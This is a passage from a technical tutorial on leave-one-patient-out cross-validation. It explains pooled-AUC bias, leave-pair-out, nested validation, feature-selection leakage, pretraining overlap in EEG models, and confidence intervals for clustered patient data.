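If every patient has the same share of positive days, holding one out doesn't change the training average. If ten patients have 80% positive days and ten have 20%, a model that outputs the training average has a pooled AUC of 0.20, because it gives lower scores to the patients with more positive days. Comparisons within a patient are all ties, so only comparisons between patients pull the AUC below 0.5. Holding out a patient with more records shifts the average more. The shift is 0.58 times the difference between the patient's share and the overall share for a patient with 220 of the 600 records, and 0.03 times that difference for one with 20.

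### Weak models suffer most

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, described the same fault under another name and explained why it depends on the strength of the signal. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid +)}{p(x\mid -)} + \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the measurements. The second comes from the shares of positive and negative cases, $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, which the model estimates from its training set. With ten positive and ten negative patients, the odds in the second term are 9 to 10 for a held-out positive and 10 to 9 for a held-out negative. The evidence in the measurements must therefore be stronger for the positive record than for the negative one by a factor of $(10/9)^2$, or about 1.23, for the two to get the same score.

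This effect lowers a strong model's AUC only slightly. If the model weighs the evidence correctly and the evidence term is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, a model with an AUC of $\Phi(z)$ on new patients has a pooled LOPO AUC of about $\Phi(z - 0.105/z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.105 is $\log(10/9)$, the value for 20 patients, half of them positive. For 100 patients with the same split, it is 0.020.

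| AUC on new patients | Pooled AUC, 20 patients | Pooled AUC, 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

So a small study can mistake a weak but real signal for a model that is worse than guessing.

Austin and colleagues found the same fault in standard models using simulated datasets with random measurements and random outcomes, where a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. Each dataset had at least 250 records, or 100 in the random forest tests. Penalised logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions are further from the training average, both averaged 0.48.

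On real data, the drop in score ranges from trivial to large. Austin and colleagues took 49 public datasets, cut each to 50 records, and compared ordinary leave-one-out with a corrected version that holds the training average constant. The median AUC was 0.74 with the ordinary method and 0.81 with the corrected one. Several datasets had an AUC of exactly 0 before the correction, and none had an AUC below 0.4 after it.

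The gains were much smaller in repeats of published biomedical analyses. AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.833 for predicting side effects of cancer immunotherapy, and from 0.692 to 0.697 for predicting preterm birth. Two models of chronic fatigue syndrome gained 0.006 and 0.021. A pooled AUC above 0.8 probably needs little correction. But the shift is larger in a study of 20 patients (1/19) than in a dataset of 50 single records (1/49), so there is more reason to suspect that a modest LOPO score is too low.

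### The bias favours weaker penalties

Strong regularisation, a heavy penalty on complexity, pulls predictions towards the training average, so the shift in that average between folds lowers the pooled score more. On Austin and colleagues' random data, which no model could predict, logistic regression had a pooled AUC of 0.48 with the weakest penalty and 0 with strong ones.

A comparison between models can therefore be wrong even when their exact scores don't matter. Geroldinger and colleagues related diabetes to waist-hip ratio and sex in 198 people, 29 of whom had the disease. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, ridge regression had an AUC of 0.468 and two less heavily penalised versions had 0.54. The three models had similar AUCs under every other validation method they tried. In their simulations, the bias for ridge regression reached −0.274, about four times that of the other two in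 the same setting.

An analyst who chooses the penalty by pooled AUC tends to choose one that is too weak. In the immunotherapy data, the best penalty strength was between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ under ordinary leave-one-out and between $10^{2}$ and $10^{5}$ after the correction. Nested cross-validation does not remove the bias if its outer loop pools predictions from leave-one-out folds.

### When the shift makes a useless model look perfect

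The held-out outcome can be inferred from the training average, so a model that used the average in the opposite direction would score higher. Austin and colleagues show this with a rule that ignores all measurements and outputs minus the training average. Its pooled AUC is 1 on any dataset. Montoya Perez and colleagues give another rule of this kind, which outputs a constant built from the inverse frequencies of the two classes.

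An analyst trying to correct the scores could unintentionally produce the same effect as these rules by subtracting each model's training average from its predictions. Suppose a model for the 20 patients outputs only 0 or 1, at random. After the subtraction, held-out positives score −0.47 or 0.53 and held-out negatives −0.53 or 0.47. Whenever the two original outputs agree, the positive record now ranks higher, so random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.75. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Austin and colleagues report this kind of inflation for a model that copies the label of the nearest training record, with AUCs above 0.8 when one outcome was rare. They advise against correcting scores after the fact.

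### Scores that do not compare folds

An average loss compares each prediction with its own outcome, not with predictions from other folds. Geroldinger and colleagues found almost no bias in leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

Accuracy usually avoids this problem too, but it can come out too low when the outcomes are evenly split. Suppose a rule predicts whichever outcome is more common in training, and there are ten positive and ten negative patients. Leaving out a positive patient makes negatives the majority, and vice versa, so the rule gets every held-out patient wrong. Averaging accuracy by patient does not help, because each patient's accuracy is 0%.

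This is compatible with the earlier result that the average LOPO loss has the right expected value, because that result assumes patients are drawn independently from the population. If the hospital recruited 20 patients at random, it would sometimes get 11 of one kind and 9 of the other, and the rule would score 55%. Over many such studies, the average score would be 50%. Fixing the numbers at ten of each makes the patients dependent, and the rule scores 0% every time.

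A simple check for any of these scores is to replace the model with one that outputs only the average outcome in the training data and run it through the same folds. If this baseline's pooled AUC is far below 0.5, the real model's pooled AUC may be too low as well.

### Rebalancing the training set

Austin and colleagues address the low score with rebalanced leave-one-out. For each held-out record, the analyst removes one randomly chosen training record with the opposite outcome, which keeps the share of positive records in the training set the same in every fold. On random data, this brought the average AUC for logistic regression back to about 0.5.

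For a diagnosis, the equivalent is to also drop one random patient from the group opposite the held-out patient's. In the hospital example, every model then trains on nine positive and nine negative patients, one fewer patient than without this step. If patients have different numbers of records, the analyst also has to give each patient equal total weight, or the positive and negative shares of the training data will still differ between folds.

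Rebalancing is harder when whole patients with mixed outcomes leave the training set. If the held-out patient had 80% positive days and the overall share is 50%, the analyst needs to also drop a patient with 20%, and there may be no such patient. Austin and colleagues face a similar problem when the outcome is a number. They remove the record that brings the training average closest to the overall average without passing it. This helped only partly on random data, where $R^2$ should be 0. The median $R^2$ was −0.016 with ordinary leave-one-out and −0.009 with this version.

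Another option is to drop individual training records instead of a whole patient. Austin and colleagues describe this for folds that each hold out $P$ records. If the full dataset has $T$ positives and $F$ negatives, they remove enough training records to leave $T-P$ positives and $F-P$ negatives every time. This fails when the outcome is rare. When the hospital predicts treatment changes, there are 29 changes among 580 decisions and each patient contributes 29 decisions, so $T-P=0$ and the training set contains no changes.

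A less wasteful rule is to limit every training set to the number of changes that remain when the patient with the most changes is held out. If no patient had more than five changes, the analyst can keep 24 in every training set, and can set the number of unchanged days in the same way. This keeps the share of changes constant across training sets and loses only a few records.

### Comparing only scores from the same model

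The alternative to rebalancing is to avoid comparing outputs from different models. Calculating an AUC for each patient and averaging them does this, but it only measures ranking within patients, and it is impossible when the diagnosis is fixed because each patient then has only one class.

Patient-wise k-fold cross-validation can compare patients with each other. With two positive and two negative patients in each of five folds, for example, the analyst calculates an AUC in each fold and averages the five. Parker and colleagues recommend averaging AUCs rather than pooling predictions for this reason. However, averaging compares only patients in the same fold. In this example, it covers 20 of the 100 possible positive–negative pairs of patients, and the result depends on which 20.

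Leave-pair-out cross-validation covers all 100. The analyst holds out one positive and one negative patient together, trains on the other 18, and records how often the model ranks the positive patient's records above the negative patient's. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative patients, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} A_{ik}$$

where $A_{ik}$ is the share of correct rankings between positive patient $i$ and negative patient $k$, counting ties as half. Both patients get their scores from the same model, so the constant $c$ cancels. Wang (2026), in *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams*, used this design for sensor measurements from ten people with cancer and ten healthy people, and removed all of both patients' measurements from each training set.

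The evidence for leave-pair-out is good. Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011), in *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, found it almost unbiased in simulations, with variance as low as the best alternatives. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, found that leave-one-out was biased in two clinical datasets, while leave-pair-out and ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times were not. These studies held out single records, but the reason for the improvement also applies when whole patients are held out.

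Leave-pair-out also works with mixed outcomes, where rebalancing works less well. The analyst holds out every pair of patients, whatever their outcomes, and compares the positive records of each with the negative records of the other. For 20 patients, that takes 190 fits instead of 20, which is quick for a logistic regression but not for a large network. The cancer-imaging network described earlier took 15 hours per fold. With 22 patients, it would need 231 fits, or 144 days on one machine.

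*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) discusses paired k-fold, a version for fixed diagnoses that takes less computation. The analyst divides the positive patients and the negative patients into $K$ groups each, then holds out each combination of one positive and one negative group in turn. With $K = 5$, 25 fits cover all 100 pairs, but each model trains on only 16 patients.

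Leave-pair-out gives an AUC but not the overall ranking of patients that a clinic needs to choose a cut-off. Montoya Perez and colleagues produce a ranking by treating the comparisons as a tournament. They hold out every pair, including pairs with the same outcome, and rank each case by how often it scores higher than the case it is paired with. In their tests on prostate scans, the AUC from this ranking was close to the leave-pair-out value, while the AUC from pooled leave-one-out was clearly too low with ridge regression. The comparisons can form loops, in which A scores above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison uses a different model. Many loops are a sign that the model changes a lot when a single case is removed from the training set.

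## Tuning and feature selection that have already seen the held-out patient

A LOPO loop can hold out every patient correctly and still overstate performance if the analyst used data from all the patients to make a choice beforehand. The choice may be which measurements (features) to use, how heavily to penalise complexity, where to put the cut-off for a "yes", when to stop training or which type of model to fit. Each held-out patient's outcome has then influenced the model that LOPO tests on that patient. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement selection bias.

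### The best of many useless features

Suppose the hospital wants to predict a diagnosis in its 20 patients from 1,000 candidate features. Each feature is a yes-or-no characteristic that stays the same in all of a patient's records. All the features are useless because each patient's values are coin flips unrelated to the diagnosis. The analyst checks how well each feature matches the diagnosis across all 20 patients, keeps the best one, and only then runs LOPO. A feature that nearly always disagrees with the diagnosis also counts as a good match, because a model can reverse it.

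The probability that a given feature agrees with the diagnosis in at least 17 of 20 patients, or disagrees in at least 17, is

$$2 \times \frac{1140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = 0.00258$$

If 1,000 independent binary features each match a binary outcome half the time by chance, the probability that at least one matches the outcome or its reverse in 17 or more of 20 patients is $1 - (1 - 0.00258)^{1000}$, or 92%. If the best feature, selected using all 20 patients, matches the outcome in 17, it matches in 16 or 17 of the 19 training patients in every fold. The model therefore learns the same rule each time and is right for 17 of the 20 held-out patients, which gives a LOPO accuracy of 85%. On new patients, the rule is right half the time.

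The bias grows with the number of candidates. The table shows the average LOPO accuracy when the analyst picks the best feature in advance.

| Useless candidate features | Average LOPO accuracy | Accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 50% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 50% |

Having 30 records per patient does not help, because each feature has the same value in all 30. Adding patients reduces the problem, so with 200 patients the best of 1,000 useless features would average about 62%.

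The remedy is to repeat the search in every fold, using only the 19 training patients. The selected feature's value for the held-out patient is still a coin flip, so the expected accuracy is 50%.

Baygin and colleagues give a similar example in their tutorial, with 60 cases, 10,000 noise features and random labels. Accuracy is 93.3% when the analyst selects features before cross-validation and 51.7% when the analyst selects them inside it. They constructed these figures for teaching rather than simulating them, but a gap of this size is consistent with the calculation above.

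Shuffling the diagnoses among the patients exposes the fault if the analyst then repeats the whole analysis, including the search. In the example with 1,000 features, accuracy on the shuffled data would again average about 86%, whereas a sound analysis would average about 50%. If the analyst shuffles the diagnoses only after choosing the feature, accuracy averages about 50% and the analysis wrongly appears sound.

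### Settings, cut-offs and stopping points

Most models have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. Analysts often run cross-validation once for each candidate value and keep the one with the lowest error. It is a mistake to then report that lowest error as the model's performance.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal groups and 6,000 gene measurements per sample. The measurements had the same distribution in both groups, so the true error of any model was 50%. For a support vector machine, they ran leave-one-out for each combination of values in a grid of two settings. They chose the three best genes again in every fold, so only the choice of settings used all the samples. The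 lowest error in the grid still averaged 41.7%. For shrunken centroids, which has one setting, the lowest 10-fold cross-validation error averaged 37.8%. With each method, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple case. Suppose $k$ settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. If the estimates are independent, the probability that the lowest one is too low is

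$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

For 12 settings, that is 99.98%. Real estimates are correlated, because similar settings give similar models, so the probability is lower in practice.

The bias is much smaller with more data and few settings. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared tuning a flexible classifier's two settings once on all the data with tuning them separately within each fold, using 13 public datasets of about 200 to several thousand records. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. Even a bias of this size can matter when comparing methods. The largest was on a breast cancer dataset, where three properly tuned classifiers differed by only about 0.2 points.

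Cawley and Talbot also found that a long search can make the model itself worse. On simulated datasets of 64 records, the true error fell on average for the first 30 to 40 steps of the search and then slowly rose, while the cross-validation error kept falling.

Choosing a cut-off has the same effect. Suppose a model gives each of ten positive and ten negative patients a random score, and the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the most correct predictions. The expected number correct is

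$$10 + \frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\binom{20}{10-k} = 12.3$$

This is an accuracy of 62% for a model that knows nothing. AUC avoids this particular bias because it needs no cut-off.

With a neural network, the analyst must also choose when to stop training. If they check the held-out patient's error after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest error, they have used that patient's outcomes to select the model. Comparing several types of model and reporting only the best LOPO score is the same kind of mistake.

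### Preparation that never uses the outcome

Standardizing measurements once across all patients uses no outcomes, but it lets the held-out patient influence the means and standard deviations. If 20 patients have equally many records, including the held-out patient shifts the mean by a twentieth of the difference between that patient's mean and the mean of the others. The effect on the score is usually small, but it can be larger when groups of records differ systematically.

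Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 240 records in four batches. The measurements shift from batch to batch, and the share of positive records rises from 25% in the first batch to 75% in the last. Accuracy is 88.3% when the analyst calculates the means and standard deviations from all the records and 82.5% when the analyst uses only the training records. The lower figure may still overstate accuracy on a new batch, because every fold contains records from all four batches.

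*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software for finding such faults, cites earlier work showing that data preparation can bias cross-validation even when it doesn't use the outcomes. Korkmaz also shows that a correct split does little to protect against a feature computed from the outcomes. In simulated data on 40 people with three records each, AUC was 0.54 with patient-wise folds. Adding each person's own share of positive outcomes as a feature raised it to 0.92 with the same folds.

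### Nested leave-one-patient-out validation

Nested LOPO repeats every modeling choice, including tuning and feature selection, for each held-out patient, using only the other patients' data. An inner loop makes these choices, and the outer loop estimates performance. For the hospital's 20 patients, it works as follows.

1. Set aside all records of one patient.
2. Divide the other 19 patients into five inner folds, four with four patients and one with three.
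3. For each candidate combination of settings, hold out each inner fold in turn. Fit every learned step on the remaining inner patients, including filling gaps, scaling, selecting features and training the model, and score the result on the inner fold.
4. Choose the combination with the best average score. Decide in advance how to break ties, for example in favour of the simpler model.
5. Refit every step on all 19 patients with the chosen combination.
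6. Predict the outer patient's records once and note the loss.
7. Start again from step 1 with the next patient, carrying nothing over.

The analyst also uses the inner loop to choose any cut-off or stopping point the model needs. Fixed operations, such as converting units, can come before the split because they use nothing estimated from the data.

The inner folds also have to be split by patient. Baygin and colleagues point out that tuning on inner folds split by record can select settings that help the model recognise patients. The outer score would still be a valid estimate, but of a worse model. Using a pooled AUC from leave-one-out folds as the inner score also tends to select penalties that are too weak, as the previous section explained.

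With $n$ patients, $K$ inner folds and $C$ candidate combinations, the number of model fits is

$$n\,(KC + 1)$$

The table gives the count for 20 patients.

| Inner loop | Combinations tried | Model fits |
|---|---|---|
| None, everything fixed in advance | 1 | 20 |
| 5 patient-wise folds | 12 | 1,220 |
| 19 folds, one patient each | 12 | 4,580 |
| 5 patient-wise folds | 100 | 10,020 |
| 5 patient-wise folds | 1,024 | 102,420 |

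Just five settings with four values each produce a grid of 1,024 combinations. Trying 100 of them at random saves about 90% of the work. For a slow model, even the smallest search may be impossible. The neural network on colon images described earlier took 7 hours per fit, so 1,220 fits would take almost a year on one machine. The analyst can instead fix the settings in advance, perhaps from earlier studies of other patients. Ordinary LOPO is then valid, and nesting is unnecessary.

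The chosen combination may differ between outer folds. This is acceptable because the outer score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of combination. Large differences suggest that the data are not enough to tell which settings are better. To build the model for the ward, the analyst runs steps 2 to 5 once more on all 20 patients, which takes another 61 fits with 12 combinations.

According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone described the procedure now called nested cross-validation decades before Varma and Simon tested it. There is good evidence that it works. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that, on pure noise, nested cross-validation's performance estimates stayed at chance level at every sample size, while methods that pooled training and test data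 gave estimates that were too optimistic.

Varma and Simon's nested estimate of the error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. They attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but when the measurements are useless, one more sample doesn't improve the model. A likelier cause is the distributional bias described in the previous section.

### A study in which nesting changed little

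*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, the study that predicted fear of another knee injury from sideways hops, compared plain LOPO with nested LOPO. The nested version held out each of the 72 people in turn and chose settings using three inner folds split by patient. The two accuracies differed by at most 0.02 for all ten types of model. Accuracy rose from 0.65 with plain LOPO to 0.67 with nested LOPO for XGBoost, and fell from 0.68 to 0.66 for gradient boosting.

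The plain version used default settings for every model, so there was no tuning bias for nesting to remove. The comparison shows that tuning barely improved these models, but it doesn't show that careless tuning does little harm. To measure the tuning bias, the team would have needed a third version that tried every combination of settings under plain LOPO and reported the best score. The bias would be the gap between that score and the nested one.

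The choice among the ten types of model also stayed outside the nested loop. K-nearest neighbours had the highest nested accuracy, 0.68. That figure is likely to be slightly too high as an estimate of the best model's performance, because it is the highest of ten scores.

The team's feature selection raises a more serious doubt. They calculated 624 descriptors of each hop, such as average hip rotation, and used statistical tests to remove uninformative ones. They then ranked the rest by importance in a gradient boosting model and kept the top ten for all later experiments. They state that no information from the test folds influenced these ten features. Their reason is that they fixed the features before cross-validation began, using biomechanical reasoning and a single ranking instead of a search repeated in each fold.

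In LOPO, each of the 72 people is the test patient in one fold, so ranking features before the split avoids leakage only if the ranking uses other people's data. The paper mentions no other people and describes the data behind the ranking as "pooled training data" without identifying whose they were. If they came from the same 72 people, every held-out person's answer about fear helped to choose the features. Repeating the ranking on each fold's training data would have prevented this. Nested LOPO did not prevent it, because its outer loop used the same ten features.

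By the coin-flip calculation, the best of 624 useless yes-or-no features would match the fear label in about 50 of 72 people, an accuracy of 69%. The study's LOPO accuracies were between 62% and 69%. The comparison is rough because many of the study's features overlap, which reduces the number of independent chances of a match, and because the models used ten features instead of one.

The statistical tests may also have been poor at screening out useless descriptors. Each person contributed 8.7 hops on average. If a test treats all 623 hops as independent, a useless descriptor that is constant within each person passes at the 5% level about half the time, before any correction for multiple testing.

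The models may still have learned something. In a companion study, the team applied a neural network with fixed settings to the full motion recordings, without ranking any features, and reported a LOPO accuracy of 75.6%. That suggests the hops do contain some sign of fear. The comparison between validation schemes is more trustworthy than the accuracies, because all the schemes used the same ten features. The ranking is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between record-wise and patient-wise scores.

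### Pretrained models that may have met the test patients

A team with few patients may take a model pretrained on a large collection of data and adapt it to the task. LOPO excludes the held-out patient from the adaptation but not from the pretraining, which may have included that patient's recordings if they belong to a public dataset.

This has happened with models for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) compares the pretraining data of several EEG models with the datasets used to test them. One published model had trained, with labels, on 20 of the 24 case folders in a test dataset. Those 20 folders supplied 88.6% of the test records. Another model had probably seen the signals of all ten test subjects in a different dataset, but never their labels.

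Such overlap can make comparisons between models meaningless. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), the model BIOT ranked first on a dataset included in its pretraining, so its rank is not evidence that it works on new patients. Every pretrained model's training data overlapped with a second dataset, and the study does not estimate any model's advantage there. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that five of the six models it covers were pretrained on data from the same hospital archive as some of its test sets.

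The problem also affects models for other time-ordered data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unintentionally included three test datasets that some of the models had already been trained on.

Training on the held-out patient's labels is a more serious fault than training on the signals alone, because the model can memorize the labels. Training on the signals alone is like including the test patient when scaling the data, although a large model can retain far more than a mean and a standard deviation. *NOMAD-EEG* (2026) found that none of the models it compared had been trained on the labels of its test sets, but it treats results on datasets that overlap with the training data as performance on familiar data.

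Overlap between the pretraining data and the test patients may have a limited effect on rankings. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), the top models kept their order in a ranking that took overlap into account. This is reassuring for someone choosing between those models, but overlap could still have inflated their scores without changing the order. Measuring the inflation directly would require pretraining the same model again without the test patients.

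In a LOPO study, the analyst can check whether the model's documentation mentions the test dataset or any larger archive that contains it. *Brain4FMs* (2026) leaves out some combinations of model and dataset where an overlap is known or cannot be ruled out. A hospital's own unpublished recordings are a safer test. If the hospital pretrains a model on its own 20 patients, the analyst has to repeat the pretraining in every outer fold, because it is then a learned step.

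### What nesting cannot fix

Nested LOPO accounts for automated choices, but not for choices people make after seeing its results. Suppose the team gets a disappointing nested score, adds a feature, removes a few noisy records and runs the analysis again. If they keep the change because the score went up, they have used the outer patients' data for selection.

Saeb and colleagues are the main advocates of holding out whole people. In their part of the debate published by Little and colleagues, they concede that the developer has seen the held-out people's data and may choose settings accordingly, even if the algorithm has never seen it. They call this implicit reuse of test data the most important issue with the method.

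Baygin and colleagues illustrate how much choosing the best score can overstate accuracy, using 50 candidate models that all have a true accuracy of 86%. If a team tests all 50 on the same 200 cases and the scores are independent, the best score averages 91.2%. In their constructed example, the model with the best score gets 92.0% on the reused cases and 86.0% on 200 new ones.

With 20 patients and one diagnosis each, the effect is much larger. A model with a true accuracy of 86% classifies all 20 correctly with probability $0.86^{20}$, or 4.9%. Among 50 independent models, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A team's successive attempts are usually similar, so their scores are correlated and the best one is less extreme. But a team can easily make more attempts than its paper reports, and readers can't correct for attempts they don't know about.

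Saeb and colleagues suggest either using a large dataset with a test set kept apart from the start or replicating the result on new people with a preregistered analysis. A study of 20 patients rarely has enough patients for a separate test set, so replication is the more realistic option. Until a replication is done, the team can write down the full analysis before looking at the outcomes, log every version it scores, and publish the number of versions with the result. If the hospital continues to admit similar patients, the team can also freeze the final model and test it once on the next ones to arrive.

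## How uncertain the score is with few patients

Even without leakage or tuning bias, a LOPO accuracy estimate can be far from the true accuracy, because the analysis tests the model on only as many people as the study recruited. The hospital study has 600 predictions but only 20 patients. A model tends to be either right on most of a patient's days or wrong on most of them, so another day from the same patient adds less information than a day from a new one.

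### Why 600 records are not 600 tests

Suppose each of $n$ patients has $m$ records. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single prediction's error, which for accuracy $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and let $\rho$ be the intraclass correlation of the model's errors. The variance of the overall accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction in front is the variance for $nm$ independent records. The term in brackets, called the design effect, arises because each record has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of the same patient's other $m-1$ records. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

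With 30 records per patient and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.3 = 9.7$, so the 600 records carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. If the accuracy is 80%, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points, compared with the ±3 an analyst would report by treating the records as independent.

| Intraclass correlation of errors | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 80% |
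|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | ±3.2 points |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 245 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 154 | ±6.3 points |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 62 | ±10.0 points |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | ±17.5 points |

Longer follow-up barely increases the effective sample size, which approaches $n/\rho$ (67 here) as $m$ grows. Recording each patient for 60 days instead of 30 raises it from 62 to 64, while recruiting 20 more patients for 30 days each doubles it to 124.

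Baygin and colleagues argue more strictly that 600 recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. This is exactly right only when $\rho = 1$, meaning the model gets either all of a person's records right or all of them wrong. Thirty is still a sensible figure to assume when nobody has estimated $\rho$.

The effective sample size depends on the correlation between the model's errors rather than between the measurements, so it can differ between outcomes in the same dataset. In the mouse recordings that Carlson and colleagues analysed, with whole mice held out, the standard deviation of the AUC across five folds was 0.014 for stress, which varied within each mouse, compared with 0.118 for genotype and 0.129 for a random label, which were both constant within each mouse.

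Unequal record counts widen the interval for a score that weights every record equally. In the earlier example with the 220-record patient, the effective sample size at $\rho = 0.3$ falls from 62 to 21, but averaging by patient keeps it at 60.

### Calculating an interval from the patients' scores

The analyst can get a rough interval without estimating $\rho$, because LOPO gives one score per patient and the standard deviation $s$ of those scores already reflects the correlation within patients. The standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. For 20 patients, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96, because 20 scores give only a rough estimate of $s$. In the hospital example, $s$ would be about 23 points, so the interval would be ±10.6 points around the mean.

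*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* reports a knee surgery study in which an extra trees model had an average LOPO accuracy of 0.67 across 72 people, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing 0.34 by $\sqrt{72}$ gives a standard error of 0.04, and hence an interval of about ±8 points, from 59% to 75%. (This interval is calculated from the published standard deviation, not quoted from the study.) Treating the 623 hops as independent would give an interval of less than ±4 points.

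The same data also show that a ranking of models can mean very little. The ten models' average accuracies ran from 0.62 to 0.69, a range narrower than the interval for any one of them. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because all the models were tested on the same people, and the difference between two models can be estimated more precisely than either model's accuracy. The study also ranked the ten models within each person. Average ranks ran from 5.19 to 6.05, a spread of 0.86. With 72 people, the average ranks of ten equally good models would be expected to spread by about 0.9, so these ranks are no evidence that any model is better than the others.

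To compare two models, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's for each patient, then calculates the standard error from those differences.

### Scores from different folds are correlated

The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ assumes that the patients' scores are independent. The scores are dependent even if the patients are independent, because the models' training sets overlap and each patient's data also helps train the models tested on the other patients.

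Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance. With one patient per fold and one loss per patient, their formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{LOPO score}) = \frac{\sigma_\ell^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\gamma = \frac{\sigma_\ell^2 - \gamma}{n} + \gamma$$

where $\sigma_\ell^2$ is the variance of one patient's loss and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two patients' losses. The usual estimate, $s^2/n$, has the expected value $(\sigma_\ell^2 - \gamma)/n$, so it misses the final $\gamma$ entirely. A small covariance is enough to matter. If the correlation between two patients' losses is 0.05 and there are 20 patients, the true variance is about twice the estimate, and the reported standard error is 30% too small.

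The hospital cannot estimate $\gamma$ from the spread of the scores. Suppose the 20 recruited patients are poor examples of the disease, so that all 20 models are worse than usual. Every score then drops by a similar amount, and the spread stays about the same. The hospital would have to repeat the whole study with new patients to see the effect.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator based on the losses from a single cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data. They first show that only squares and products of the losses could work. For leave-one-out, the expected value of such an estimator is

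$$a(\sigma_\ell^2 + \mu^2) + c(\gamma + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the average loss, and $a$ and $c$ depend on how the estimator weights the squares and products. Matching the true variance requires $a = 1/n$ and $c = (n-1)/n$, which add up to 1. But removing $\mu^2$ requires $a + c = 0$, so no choice of weights works.

The theorem does not give the size of the error. In simulations of linear regression with 30 inputs, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds contributed much of the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When they added outliers, the covariance's contribution stayed comparable to that of $\sigma_\ell^2$, even with 20 training examples per coefficient.

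According to O'Connell and Speiser, the training terms missing from the usual standard error vanish to a first approximation if the model is scored by the same smooth loss it was fitted to minimise, such as a logistic regression scored by log-loss. This does not hold for accuracy or AUC. In their simulation of a smoothing method scored by the Brier score, the training terms made up 45% of the variance, so a standard error without them would be about a quarter too small. The terms can also be negative, which makes the usual interval too wide.

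An interval that leaves out these terms can still be valid for the average performance of the $n$ models that the analyst fitted, but not for $\theta_{n-1}$, the average over all the groups of patients that the study might have recruited.

The standard deviation across folds is particularly misleading as a measure of uncertainty when authors print it after a ± sign. In the knee surgery study, the extra trees model's standard deviation was 0.34 across 72 folds of one person and 0.04 across three folds of 24 people. The second figure is smaller because averaging 24 people within a fold evens out most of the differences between them. Both results describe the same 72 people, so the three-fold result is not eight times as precise.

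Repeating the validation does not help estimate this uncertainty either. Repeated k-fold measures only how much the score depends on the random division into folds, and LOPO has only one possible division.

### Resampling patients

For scores that are not simple averages, such as a pooled F1 or a record-weighted accuracy, the analyst can use a patient-level bootstrap:

1. Run LOPO once and keep every record's prediction.
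2. Draw 20 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Take all the predictions for each drawn patient and calculate the score. A patient drawn twice counts twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing individual records instead of patients would bring back the ±3 points from the start of the section.

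The patient-level bootstrap accounts for correlation within patients, but it is less reliable with few patients. With 20 patients, its interval for an average is about 9% narrower than the one based on the 2.09 multiplier. Rare outcomes are a bigger problem. If only two of the 20 patients have the disease, 12% of the draws include neither, so their AUC can't be calculated. The bootstrap also reuses the original predictions, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training on different patients.

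### Intervals for a clustered AUC

AUC has its own formula for patients with several records, which Obuchowski published in 1997. For each positive record, the analyst calculates the share of negative records that it outranks, and for each negative record, the share of positive records that outrank it. The average of either set of shares is the AUC. The analyst then adds up each patient's deviations from the AUC and treats the patient totals, not the records, as independent. The squared standard error is

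$$\frac{S_+}{M_+} + \frac{S_-}{M_-} + \frac{2S_{\pm}}{M_+M_-}$$

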